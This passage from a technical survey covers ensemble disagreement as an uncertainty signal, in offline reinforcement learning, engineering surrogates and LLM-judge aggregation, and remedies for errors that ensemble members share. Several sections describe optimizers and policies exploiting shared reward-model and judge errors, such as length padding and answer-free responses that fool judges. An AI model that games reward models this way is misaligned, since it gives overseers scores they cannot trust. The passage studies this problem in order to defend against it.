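where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Overrating a′ therefore also raises the value of whatever leads to it.

A common precaution is to train two value networks and use the lower estimate. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tried many more than two. They tested simulated robots on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. These are their results for a one-legged hopping robot, using recordings of a policy about a third as good as the expert:

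| Method | Value networks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 50 | 7.3 |
| Minimum | 500 | 100.3 |
| Minimum with gradient penalty | 50 | 101.6 |

Across all 18 tasks with simulated walking, running and hopping robots, the average score rose from 16.2 with two networks to 84.5 with as many networks as each task needed. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that directly lowers the values of unseen actions, averaged 73.7 when the team ran it.

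More networks help because the minimum of a larger sample is lower. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the minimum lies on average 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 2.2 with 50 and 3.0 with 500. Going from 50 to 500 networks thus strengthens the penalty by only about a third. This can probably matter so much because there is a threshold at which the penalized value stops rising with distance from the recorded actions and starts to fall.

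An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to the slopes of the value estimates. Suppose all the networks agree on the value of a recorded action a. For a nearby action a + kw, where w is a direction of length 1 and k is a small distance, the variance of their estimates is approximately

k² wᵀ Var(g) w

where g is a network's gradient at a, the list of slopes that show how its estimate changes with each part of the action. If the gradients nearly coincide, the variance is small in at least one direction, and the minimum hardly penalizes actions that lie that way. In the design example, x₁ was such a direction.

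They also proved a limit on this variance for gradients scaled to length 1. If the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients is at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance is at most

k² ε (N − 1) / (Nd)

for N networks and an action made up of d numbers. With ten networks, three numbers and a similarity of at least 0.95, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.12k. If the gradients pointed evenly in all directions, it would be about 0.58k.

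Their remedy adds the average similarity between the networks' gradients to the training loss, so that the networks learn different slopes around each recorded action. With it, the hopping robot needed 50 or fewer networks instead of 200 to 500. It also worked better than rewarding disagreement directly. On recordings of an expert walking robot, the strongest version of that reward gave standard deviations of 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the robot barely walked. With the gradient penalty, the figures were 1.2 and 10.5, and the robot's total reward was 14 times as high. Rewarding disagreement raises both figures, but the networks need to agree on the recorded actions and disagree elsewhere.

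The evidence that aligned gradients cause low scores is much weaker than the evidence that the penalty raises them. An and colleagues showed that scores were higher when gradients were less aligned, but they measured alignment by the most dissimilar pair of networks. A larger ensemble is more likely to contain a very dissimilar pair by chance, so this measure would tend to fall as networks were added anyway. The evidence for the penalty comes from a comparison at 50 networks, where it raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6.

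The penalty also makes the networks disagree around recorded actions whether or not their common slope was right, so their disagreement becomes closer to a measure of distance from the data than of error. This is useful when the recordings contain good behaviour. But when they came from a hopping robot that acted at random, the penalty lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7, and a stronger one lowered it to 1.9. An and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for each task, which would be hard for a real robot that cannot try out its policies.

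### Training targets that tie the members together

The members in that study were also less independent than they appear. Each network had its own random start, but all trained towards one shared target, which contained the minimum of all their estimates. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a cautious target can make the final estimate too optimistic.

This happens because, when a network extrapolates, its prediction depends on all the training targets and can depend on some of them negatively. For example, if a straight line passes through two points, lowering one point raises the line beyond the other. Lowering one target to be cautious can therefore raise an estimate elsewhere.

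Suppose that one round of training leaves an estimate A with a standard deviation of 1 across members and an estimate B with a standard deviation of 4. A depends on a training target that contains B, with a weight of −0.5, and γ is 0.9. If the shared target subtracts one standard deviation from B, the total amount subtracted from A is

1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × 4 = −0.8

The intended penalty has become a bonus of 0.8. With independent targets, each network trains on its own estimate of B, and the method subtracts a standard deviation only at the end. If the two errors are independent, the amount subtracted is

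√(1² + (0.9 × 0.5 × 4)²) = 2.1

This version never produces a bonus, because a standard deviation cannot be negative. It passes the errors through the whole calculation and then measures their spread, whereas the shared version measures the spread first and passes it through as if it were an ordinary number.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the general result for very wide networks, then checked how easily the problem arises by running 1,000 simulations with simple linear models and random data. After they excluded runs whose estimates might not settle, 221 of the remaining runs contained at least one bonus.

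They also compared the two methods, whose programs differed by only two lines of code, on a hard navigation task. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze after learning from recordings of other routes, and it got a reward only near the goal. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 networks. Ensembles with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two versions of the largest maze with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with 4 networks. The best earlier results were 39.6 and 47.5.

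On the easier walking, running and hopping tasks, four networks with a shared minimum target did as well as four with independent targets. Increasing the number of networks to 64 made performance with the shared target significantly worse on 7 of 12 tasks, although An and colleagues had found that more networks helped. The two teams' algorithms and settings differed in other ways, so the effect of adding networks to a shared target remains unclear.

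Separate networks mattered as well as separate targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that needed less computation, including one network with several output layers, and all three failed in the mazes under most settings. In one of the language-model studies, however, a shared network with three output layers prevented most overoptimization, so sharing a network seems to work only on some problems.

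Independent targets preserve the disagreement that comes from different seeds, but they cannot create disagreement about an error that all the networks share. The rewards have no effect on the spread, just as the labels have none in the earlier formula for very wide networks. The raw spread was also too small to use directly, and Ghasemipour and colleagues got their best maze results by subtracting four or eight standard deviations. They warn that a network's architecture can be biased or the data too narrow. For such cases they add a penalty, like the one in conservative objective models, that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. The penalty was necessary when the recordings showed only expert behaviour, because networks trained without examples of bad actions have little basis for predicting the value of such actions.

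### Three tests of disagreement

Studies in engineering and science usually have the true answer for their unfamiliar inputs, so they can test disagreement in more detail. Three different properties matter:

- Disagreement should rise on unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who wants a warning that a design is unusual needs this.
- It should rank errors correctly, so that the engineer can send the least reliable predictions to a full simulation.
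- It should be large enough. Error bars and conservative aggregation both depend on its actual size.

An ensemble can pass the first two tests and fail the third, as in the earlier curve example, where disagreement rose with the error but was far too small.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports a good test of all three. Engineers at NVIDIA trained five networks from scratch to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. All 3,252 training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then tested the ensemble on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars. The first two rows of the table give pressure error and disagreement relative to fastbacks.

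| | Fastback | Notchback | Estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure error | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Disagreement about pressure | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Chance of telling the car from a fastback | – | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation with error | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Errors inside the 95% range, unadjusted | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Errors inside the 95% range, rescaled | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The third row gives the AUROC, a standard measure of detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen car of the new type produces more disagreement than a randomly chosen fastback, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ensemble detected estates well, and better than the two other methods in the study, but it could hardly detect notchbacks. Missing the notchbacks did little harm, because the predictions for them were almost as accurate as for fastbacks. For estates, disagreement clearly signalled a change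 but was a poor guide to its size, rising by 11% while the error rose by 35%.

The rank correlation of about 0.55 compares different points on the surface of one car. It is high enough to help find doubtful regions, and it falls short of 1 partly because the ensemble has few members. Under ideal conditions, a standard deviation estimated from five networks has a random error of about 35%. Disagreement was less useful for whole cars. The team used it to decide which cars to check with a full simulation, and the benefit was modest.

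On the third test, the raw disagreement understated the error even for fastbacks. Typical errors were about three times the standard deviation. Averaging five networks instead of using one lowered the relative pressure error from 0.231 to 0.208 on fastbacks and from 0.304 to 0.280 on estates. If the one network was typical, the earlier formula for the variance of a mean gives an error correlation of about 0.76 for fastbacks and 0.81 for estates. These rough estimates imply that the five networks shared most of their error, on familiar cars as well as unfamiliar ones, which may explain why their disagreement was too small.

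Rescaling corrected much of this. The team multiplied the standard deviations by factors between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on 100 other fastbacks, and the ranges then contained about 95% of the errors for all three body types. The correction worked for estates partly because the change of shape affected the friction predictions much less than the pressure predictions. It may not work for larger shifts. In a test on aircraft wings at steeper and shallower angles than in training, two other uncertainty methods had errors of 2.0 and 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation after rescaling. The study did not test an ensemble on the wings.

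Engineers usually care more about total drag than about pressure at each point, and the ensemble helped less with drag. For estate cars, the average drag error was 9.7% with one network and 9.9% with five. No method's drag uncertainty was consistently related to the drag error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that when the error comes from a bias common to all the drag predictions, an uncertainty score that varies from car to car cannot rank it.

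The estimated uncertainty in drag also depends on how the engineer calculates it. If the engineer treats the networks' disagreement at each point as independent, the deviations mostly cancel in the total. Computing the total drag separately for each of the five networks and taking the standard deviation of those totals gave a value 15 to 22 times as large.

### A turbulence model that found its worst region

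Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable case in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. Simulations of turbulent flow often use a simplified formula for the effect of small eddies, and a neural network can learn to replace it. The team trained 40 small networks, each with fewer than 1,000 weights, to reproduce a known formula with two inputs and three outputs, so they could calculate the exact error for any input.

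The formula behaves differently in two regions of its inputs. The team trained one ensemble on each region alone and tested both ensembles on the full range. Their typical error was 80 to 90 times as large as that of training on both regions. Outside the training region, the ensembles' disagreement rose and broadly followed the error.

In one of the two cases, the largest errors were not at the points farthest from the training data. The ensemble's disagreement followed the pattern of errors better than the other methods' uncertainty, which grew with distance and so was highest in the wrong place. These methods included a Gaussian process, a statistical model that measures how close an input is to the training examples. Results like this make ensembles attractive, since the differences between members evidently contained information about the function as well as about distance.

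The ensembles did worse on the third test. One was overconfident throughout the region outside its training data, and the other was overconfident at the edge of its training data. Overconfidence at the edge matters because a search that starts from known designs crosses it first. The ensembles still beat every other method in both cases on a combined score that rewards accuracy and uncertainty estimates of the right size. Grogan and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the best method overall. Their problem, a noise-free formula with only two inputs, is much simpler than most engineering tasks.

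### Inputs that have no right answer

Some unfamiliar inputs are impossible, and a surrogate should reject them. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) tested this with flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise step by step into a prediction. These networks tend to produce a plausible output for almost any input. The team argue that this happens because the networks learn smooth functions, so an input just outside the valid range leads to nearly the same steps as a valid one.

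They used the disagreement among three networks to detect invalid inputs in two tasks. In the first, the networks had to continue a path along a spiral, and the invalid inputs were points off the spiral. Disagreement separated valid from invalid points with an AUROC of 0.69. With a threshold set to accept about 95% of valid points, the ensemble also accepted 89% of the invalid ones.

The second task was to forecast a temperature map six hours ahead, and the invalid maps had an artificial hot spot in a place that had always been cold. Disagreement among three networks identified these maps with an AUROC of 0.86, although this varied noticeably between training runs. Two scores calculated from a single ordinary network reached only 0.51 and 0.60. A network that Tsakonas and colleagues trained to behave differently on deliberately altered inputs reached 0.99 on both tasks.

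Like the house numbers in the earlier image test, these inputs have no correct answer, so the results concern only the first of the three tests. Inputs are also harder to guard against when a search picks them than when researchers do, because the search looks for high scores among whatever a filter lets through. A filter that rejected 99% of invalid designs would still pass about 100 out of 10,000, and the search would pick the ones that the surrogate overrated most.

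## What makes members disagree where they should?

A useful remedy has to raise disagreement where the ensemble members share an error, or correct the error itself. Adding a random number to every prediction would make the members disagree, but just as much where they are right as where they are wrong. The table lists seven remedies, roughly in order of how much outside information they use.

| Remedy | Outside information | Main cost | What it changes |
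|---|---|---|---|
| Different settings or architectures | None, or labelled examples of a similar shift | Up to hundreds of trial networks | The spread, and accuracy a little |
| Rewarding disagreement on training inputs | None | Joint training of the members | The spread, often at the expense of accuracy |
| A fixed random function in each member | A guess at the right size | A second network per member | The spread |
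| Forced disagreement on new inputs | Unlabelled inputs from the new region | About twice the computation per training step | The spread, until someone adds labels |
| Distance from the training data | A guess at the right size | One extra matrix | Replaces the spread |
| Modelling how judges depend on each other | Assumptions about quality and bias | Scores from every judge on many items | The combined score |
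| Labelling what a search finds | True scores | New measurements and retraining | The shared error itself |

Only labels add information about the truth. The other remedies change the spread, replace it or rely on an assumption.

### Different settings and architectures

The simplest change is to train each member with different settings. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 100 random combinations of settings, such as how strongly to penalize large weights. They picked the networks that worked best together on validation images, retrained them from several random starts and selected the best four. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a single ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 68.2%. An ordinary ensemble of four reached 72.6%, and the ensemble with varied settings reached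 74.2%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, all the ensemble methods had similar average accuracy.

Varying the architecture helped more on distorted images than on undistorted ones. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) trained 400 networks with different architectures and picked ten that worked well together. On undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, their best ensemble had an error rate of 9.4%, compared with 9.7% for the best ensemble with a single architecture. On the most heavily distorted photographs, the rates were 37.4% and 41.1%.

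Much of the benefit came from the data used to choose the members. Zaidi and colleagues chose them using labelled validation images that they had distorted, though in different ways from the test images. In another of their comparisons, an ensemble of three copies of the architecture that did best on ordinary validation images had an error rate of 46.3% on the most distorted test images. The error rate was 37.1% for three copies of an architecture chosen using distorted images, and 32.5% for three different architectures chosen the same way. In this comparison, about two thirds of the improvement therefore came from choosing with shifted data, and one third from varying the architecture.

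Using stronger members can also improve an ensemble more than using more varied ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained image networks. When the members were equally good on average, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with one architecture. Using stronger networks helped far more, even though they disagreed less.

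Changing the members' settings or architectures adds nothing to the training data. In the earlier example where length always matched quality, members with small weight penalties of different strengths would all still overrate a padded response. Pretraining reward models separately gave them more useful variety, but they still shared tendencies such as rewarding long summaries.

### Rewarding disagreement on the training data

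Another approach builds disagreement into the training loss. Let diversity be the average loss of the members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. For squared error, this is the disagreement in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. The members then train together to minimize

loss of the averaged prediction + (1 − β) × diversity

With β = 0, this is ordinary training, because the two terms add up to the members' average loss. A larger β reduces the penalty on disagreement. At β = 1, only the error of the members' average prediction counts, so two members could predict 0 and 20 for a training example whose true value is 10 without any penalty, because their average is exactly right.

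Abe and colleagues tested this loss and three similar ones on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Encouraging diversity in 86 ensembles of small networks improved 73% of them. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5% accurate with β = 0, 71.1% with β = 0.5 and 70.2% with β = 0.9. Discouraging diversity did not harm 74% of the large-network ensembles.

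Encouraging diversity can hurt large classifiers because they are already right and confident on most inputs. Suppose three members each give the right class a probability of 0.98. They can only differ noticeably if at least one becomes less confident. If one falls to 0.60, the average drops to 0.85, and the other two cannot make up for it because no probability can exceed 1. Numerical predictions have no such limit, so predictions of 9 and 11 can average to the correct 10. Consistent with this explanation, Abe and colleagues found that encouraging diversity could help even large networks when they predicted numbers.

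In the same study, most of the predictions that became more diverse were ones an ordinary ensemble would have got right. This is hard to avoid, because a training method that raised disagreement only on mistakes would be a nearly perfect error detector.

The study measured accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities, mostly on familiar kinds of images. It did not test whether the extra disagreement gave better warnings far from the training data. There is little reason to expect that it did, because the loss rewards disagreement on inputs with known answers. The gradient penalty of An and colleagues is better suited to this purpose, because it makes the members' slopes differ around the training inputs while the members still fit those inputs.

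### A fixed random function in each member

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to keep members apart where data are missing. Each member consists of two networks, and its prediction is

f(x) + p(x)

Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks, f and p. Each member has its own p, whose random weights never change, while training adjusts f so that the sum fits the data. On the training inputs, f learns to cancel p, so the members agree. Farther away, nothing forces f to cancel p, so p still affects each member's prediction and the members can disagree.

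The two-feature example shows how this works. Let p = p₁q + p₂ℓ, where q is quality, ℓ is length, and p₁ and p₂ are random numbers with standard deviation s. If f starts at zero, gradient descent changes its two weights equally, and the member's total weight on length becomes

0.5 + (p₂ − p₁)/2

This weight has a standard deviation of s/√2 across members. The table shows how the scores change when someone pads a response with 10 units of length, which should not affect its score.

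| Standard deviation s | Average rise in score | Disagreement about the rise | Rise in the lowest of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.1 | −3.2 |

With s = 1, the disagreement is as large as the error, and the minimum rule rejects the padding, but the average is still wrong by 5. The minimum rule would also reject a response whose quality rose by 10 with no added length, because the weight on quality varies just as much. Every value of s fits the training data equally well, so the designer has to choose one.

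Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normal noise, training each member on labels with fresh noise added makes the members exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that combines prior beliefs with the data. The members then disagree by the right amount if the prior beliefs were right. They prove the same for anchoring, which uses a penalty instead of a second network to pull each member's weights towards its own set of random values.

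Osband and colleagues tested both methods in deep networks, using an agent that moves down a grid, going left or right at each of N steps. Each step right carries a small penalty, and only a path that always goes right reaches the reward, so random exploration needs about 2ᴺ attempts. If an ordinary ensemble has seen no reward, its members may all predict zero everywhere. When each of 20 members included a random function, the agent learned grids of up to 60 steps, and the number of attempts grew roughly as N³. Anchoring gave little or no benefit. The team suggest that constraining a large network's weights is a poor way to control its output.

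Anchoring did poorly with images too. In the tests by Zaidi and colleagues, it raised the error rate on the most distorted CIFAR-10 photographs from 42.9% to 44.9%, and the anchored members disagreed less than ordinary ones. For the version with a second network, *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) replaced purely random functions with ones designed to differ as much as possible, and agents then learned control and exploration tasks from fewer trials.

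These successes come from exploration, where the agent tries the actions that its ensemble members disagree about and then sees the true reward. Too much disagreement slows the agent down, but the trials correct its errors. An engineer who searches with a fixed set of past measurements doesn't get that correction, so a poor choice of s either leads the search to bad designs or keeps it from good ones.

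### Disagreement on inputs from the new region

Sometimes people have unlabelled examples of the inputs they are worried about, such as scans from a new hospital. They can then train members to agree on the old data and disagree on the new.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT. They train one classifier normally, then train another to fit the same labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with it on the new inputs. With two classes, the penalty is

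−log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for each class. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.95, the penalty is 2.35. If the new classifier gives it 0.05 instead, the penalty is only 0.10.

The method has a better justification than simply adding variety. Let E(h₁, h₂) be the average difference between two classifiers on the new inputs, and suppose that the true function h* also fits the training data. Then

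E(h₁, h*) ≤ max E(h₁, h₂)

where the maximum runs over all classifiers h₂ that fit the training data. Since h* is one of them, the most different one must be at least as far from h₁ as the truth is. The largest possible disagreement is therefore an upper limit on the error. In practice, training may not find the most different classifier, so the observed disagreement can fall below this limit. The limit also fails if the labels are biased, because the true function then doesn't fit the training data.

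Two classifiers can disagree on every input and still use the same features, as when one always gives the opposite of the other's answer. DivDis, developed independently by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore aims for predictions that are statistically independent on the new inputs. In their example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. If the unlabelled pictures also include cows on sand and camels on grass, a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background give unrelated answers, so training can separate the two.

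Someone still has to find out which classifier is right, and one label for a cow in the desert is enough. DivDis selects 16 inputs by default for labeling, choosing those where its classifiers differ most. Lee, Yao and Finn tested it on tasks where an irrelevant feature predicted every training label. With four labels from the new region, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Forcing the classifiers to disagree made each label more useful, but the labels were still needed to identify the relevant feature.

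Until those labels arrive, forcing the classifiers to disagree can do harm. If the original classifier was already right about the new inputs, the other one has to learn wrong answers to differ from it. Abe and colleagues found the same problem on a different set of inputs.

Whether members share layers also matters. The classifiers in DivDis are output layers on one shared network, so they cannot use a feature that the network has discarded. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to a related method with a fixed pretrained encoder, and the members of their own ensemble share no layers.

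A search adds another difficulty because the new inputs do not exist until the optimizer proposes them. An engineer could run the search, retrain the members to disagree on the unlabelled inputs it proposes, and search again. Pagliardini and colleagues did something similar in a small two-dimensional test, using inputs altered to change a classifier's answer. The second classifier learned a more complicated boundary that the first had ignored, and the ensemble became uncertain where the two disagreed. In a large design space, however, each new search could move to a region where the retrained members agree again.

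### Distance instead of disagreement

After finding tendencies that every reward model shared, Eisenstein and colleagues recommended uncertainty estimates that depend on the distance from the training data. Such an estimate can be high even when all the members agree, and it doesn't require an ensemble.

One way to calculate it uses the features h(x) that a trained network passes to its output layer. The formula comes from Bayesian linear regression, which is also the starting point for Osband and colleagues:

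s²(x) = h(x)ᵀ (HᵀH/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹ h(x)

Here H lists the features of all the training examples, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is the designer's assumed variance for the output weights. s is small in directions that many training examples share, because HᵀH is large there. It depends only on λ in directions that no training example uses.

In the two-feature example, every training response lies on the line where quality equals length. A padded response with quality 3 and length 13 lies far from that line, and with λ = 1 its s is 7.1. A single network therefore gives the same warning as the ensemble with random functions of size 1, using a fraction of the compute. It also has the same weakness, because the designer chooses λ and the warning is equally strong for real improvements.

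The warning also depends on the features the network learned. Suppose the network keeps only the sum of quality and length, which is enough to fit the training data perfectly. The padded response then has a feature value of 16, the same as an ordinary response with quality 8 and length 8. Its distance from the training data is therefore almost zero, even though its score is wrong by 5. The networks Shah and colleagues trained ignored useful inputs in much the same way.

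Distance can also be large for reasons unrelated to the score. Osband and colleagues make this objection to exploration methods that reward an agent for visiting rare states. Even in a simple linear task, rarity did not match the actual uncertainty about the reward. In one of the turbulence tests, distance also predicted error less well than disagreement did.

The strength of a distance penalty is also hard to choose. In the earlier curve example, the ensemble's average beyond x = 1 was the line 0.75 + 0.5(x − 1), and the true maximum was at x = 2. Subtracting k(x − 1)² moves the highest predicted point to x = 1 + 0.25/k. With k = 0.25, the search finds the true maximum, which it couldn't do by subtracting any multiple of the disagreement. With k = 1 it stops at x = 1.25, and with k = 0.05 it runs to the end of the range at x = 4. The right value depends on how the true curve bends outside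 the data, which the engineer doesn't know.

### Separating quality from the judges' shared bias

Two recent methods try to remove shared bias from the scores of a panel of language models. Both need assumptions about how true quality differs from shared error, because the two can't be separated using the scores alone.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as a mixture:

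score of judge j = aⱼ × quality + bⱼ × bias + noise

The judges may share one or more biases, such as a preference for long answers. The method first calculates how the scores of each pair of judges are related after accounting for all the other judges' scores. It then splits these relations into a few direct links between pairs and a part that comes from hidden factors affecting many judges. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

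This identification assumes that the factors are independent and that their weight patterns are orthogonal, meaning the products aⱼbⱼ add up to zero. It still works with small departures from this. But if every judge's score is quality plus half the length, there is only one pattern, and the method would recover that sum as "quality".

The assumption alone can also remove most of the problem. If all judges respond equally to quality, their bias weights have to add up to zero (for example 1, 1, −1 and −1), so the plain average cancels the bias too. If the judges are also equally noisy, CARE-SVD has no advantage over the plain average, so its gains have to come from differences between the judges or from the direct links.

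Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized judges on 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, CARE-SVD always had the lowest error, on average 17% lower than simply averaging the judges' scores. Results were less consistent on the other six, where the judges classified or compared responses. A more elaborate version, CARE-Tensor, looks for three groups of judges that are independent of each other once the quality and the bias are known.

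| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six datasets. CARE-SVD did worse than the average on three of them, perhaps because quality was not the strongest factor there. A user without labels could not have seen that it did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to pick the right factor when in doubt.

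Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, address yes-or-no votes. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. Their model gives the log odds that the right answer is yes as

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where the last sum runs over pairs of judges. An ordinary weighted vote lacks this sum. Suppose b₀ = −3 and each aⱼ = 2, and two of three judges vote yes. The weighted vote gives log odds of 1, or a 73% probability of yes. If those two judges tend to make the same mistakes and their pair term is −2, the log odds are −1 and the probability is 27%, because the second yes adds nothing to the first.

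The researchers fitted the model to unlabelled votes from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The fitting alternates between estimating the right answer for each item and adjusting the weights. Compared with a weighted majority vote, the model raised accuracy from 82% to 90% when the judges decided whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% for toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% for errors in summaries.

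These gains depend on the right answer being the hidden difference that best explains the votes. If the judges voted mainly on response length, the fitted "right answer" could be length. The model also includes only pairwise dependence between judges, and Chen's two three-member cases showed that pairs do not determine how often all members fail together. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that accounting for dependence can beat any method that assumes independence, but their proof assumes the true model is known. They do not yet have a guarantee for a model fitted to data.

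An optimizer could also change the patterns that either method relies on. Zhao and colleagues tested responses that contain no answer but tend to fool judges. A majority vote accepted the words "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. But CARE-Tensor still accepted the word "Solution" 37% of the time, and a policy trained on its verdicts would need to find only one such response.

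### Labelling what the search finds

The most direct remedy is to let the search find inputs that the ensemble overrates, then measure their true scores and retrain the members on the results. In the earlier design example, the true score was 10 − x₁² − x₂², but all five surrogates predicted that score plus 2x₁, which led the search to (1, 0).

Suppose all the past designs had x₁ = 0, so the data did not determine the slope in x₁. If the slope is a, the prediction at (1, 0) is 9 + a. An engineer measures this design and gets 9, so a must be 0. Retraining all five surrogates with this one result removes their shared error, which adding more members could not have done.

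The engineer has to use the predicted score to choose which designs to measure. A method that measured only the designs with the most disagreement would never have picked this one, because the surrogates agreed on it completely. DivDis can use disagreement to choose which examples to label because it first trains its classifiers to disagree.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. It trains a policy to find unusual, poor responses that a reward model scores highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. The paper reports that the retrained reward models made RLHF more stable. An automatic method like this needs a way to tell that a response is poor, and if it uses another reward model, it will miss the errors that both models share.

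Rentschler and Roberts found that giving their evaluator a small share of the correct answers can help a lot when those answers cover the inputs that an optimizer exploits. Labelling high-scoring summaries did not help Gleave and Irving, but they chose from only a few random comparisons at a time, which is a much weaker search.

The number of labels needed depends on how many ways the members can be wrong together. If the surrogates had ten wrong slopes instead of one, the search would exploit all ten in a single design, and measuring that design would give only their combined effect. Determining ten unknown slopes takes at least ten measurements, and each round requires a new search and more training.

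The new labels also have to be better than the old ones. Raters who slightly prefer long summaries may overrate the long summaries that a search finds, and retraining on their ratings would reinforce the mistake.
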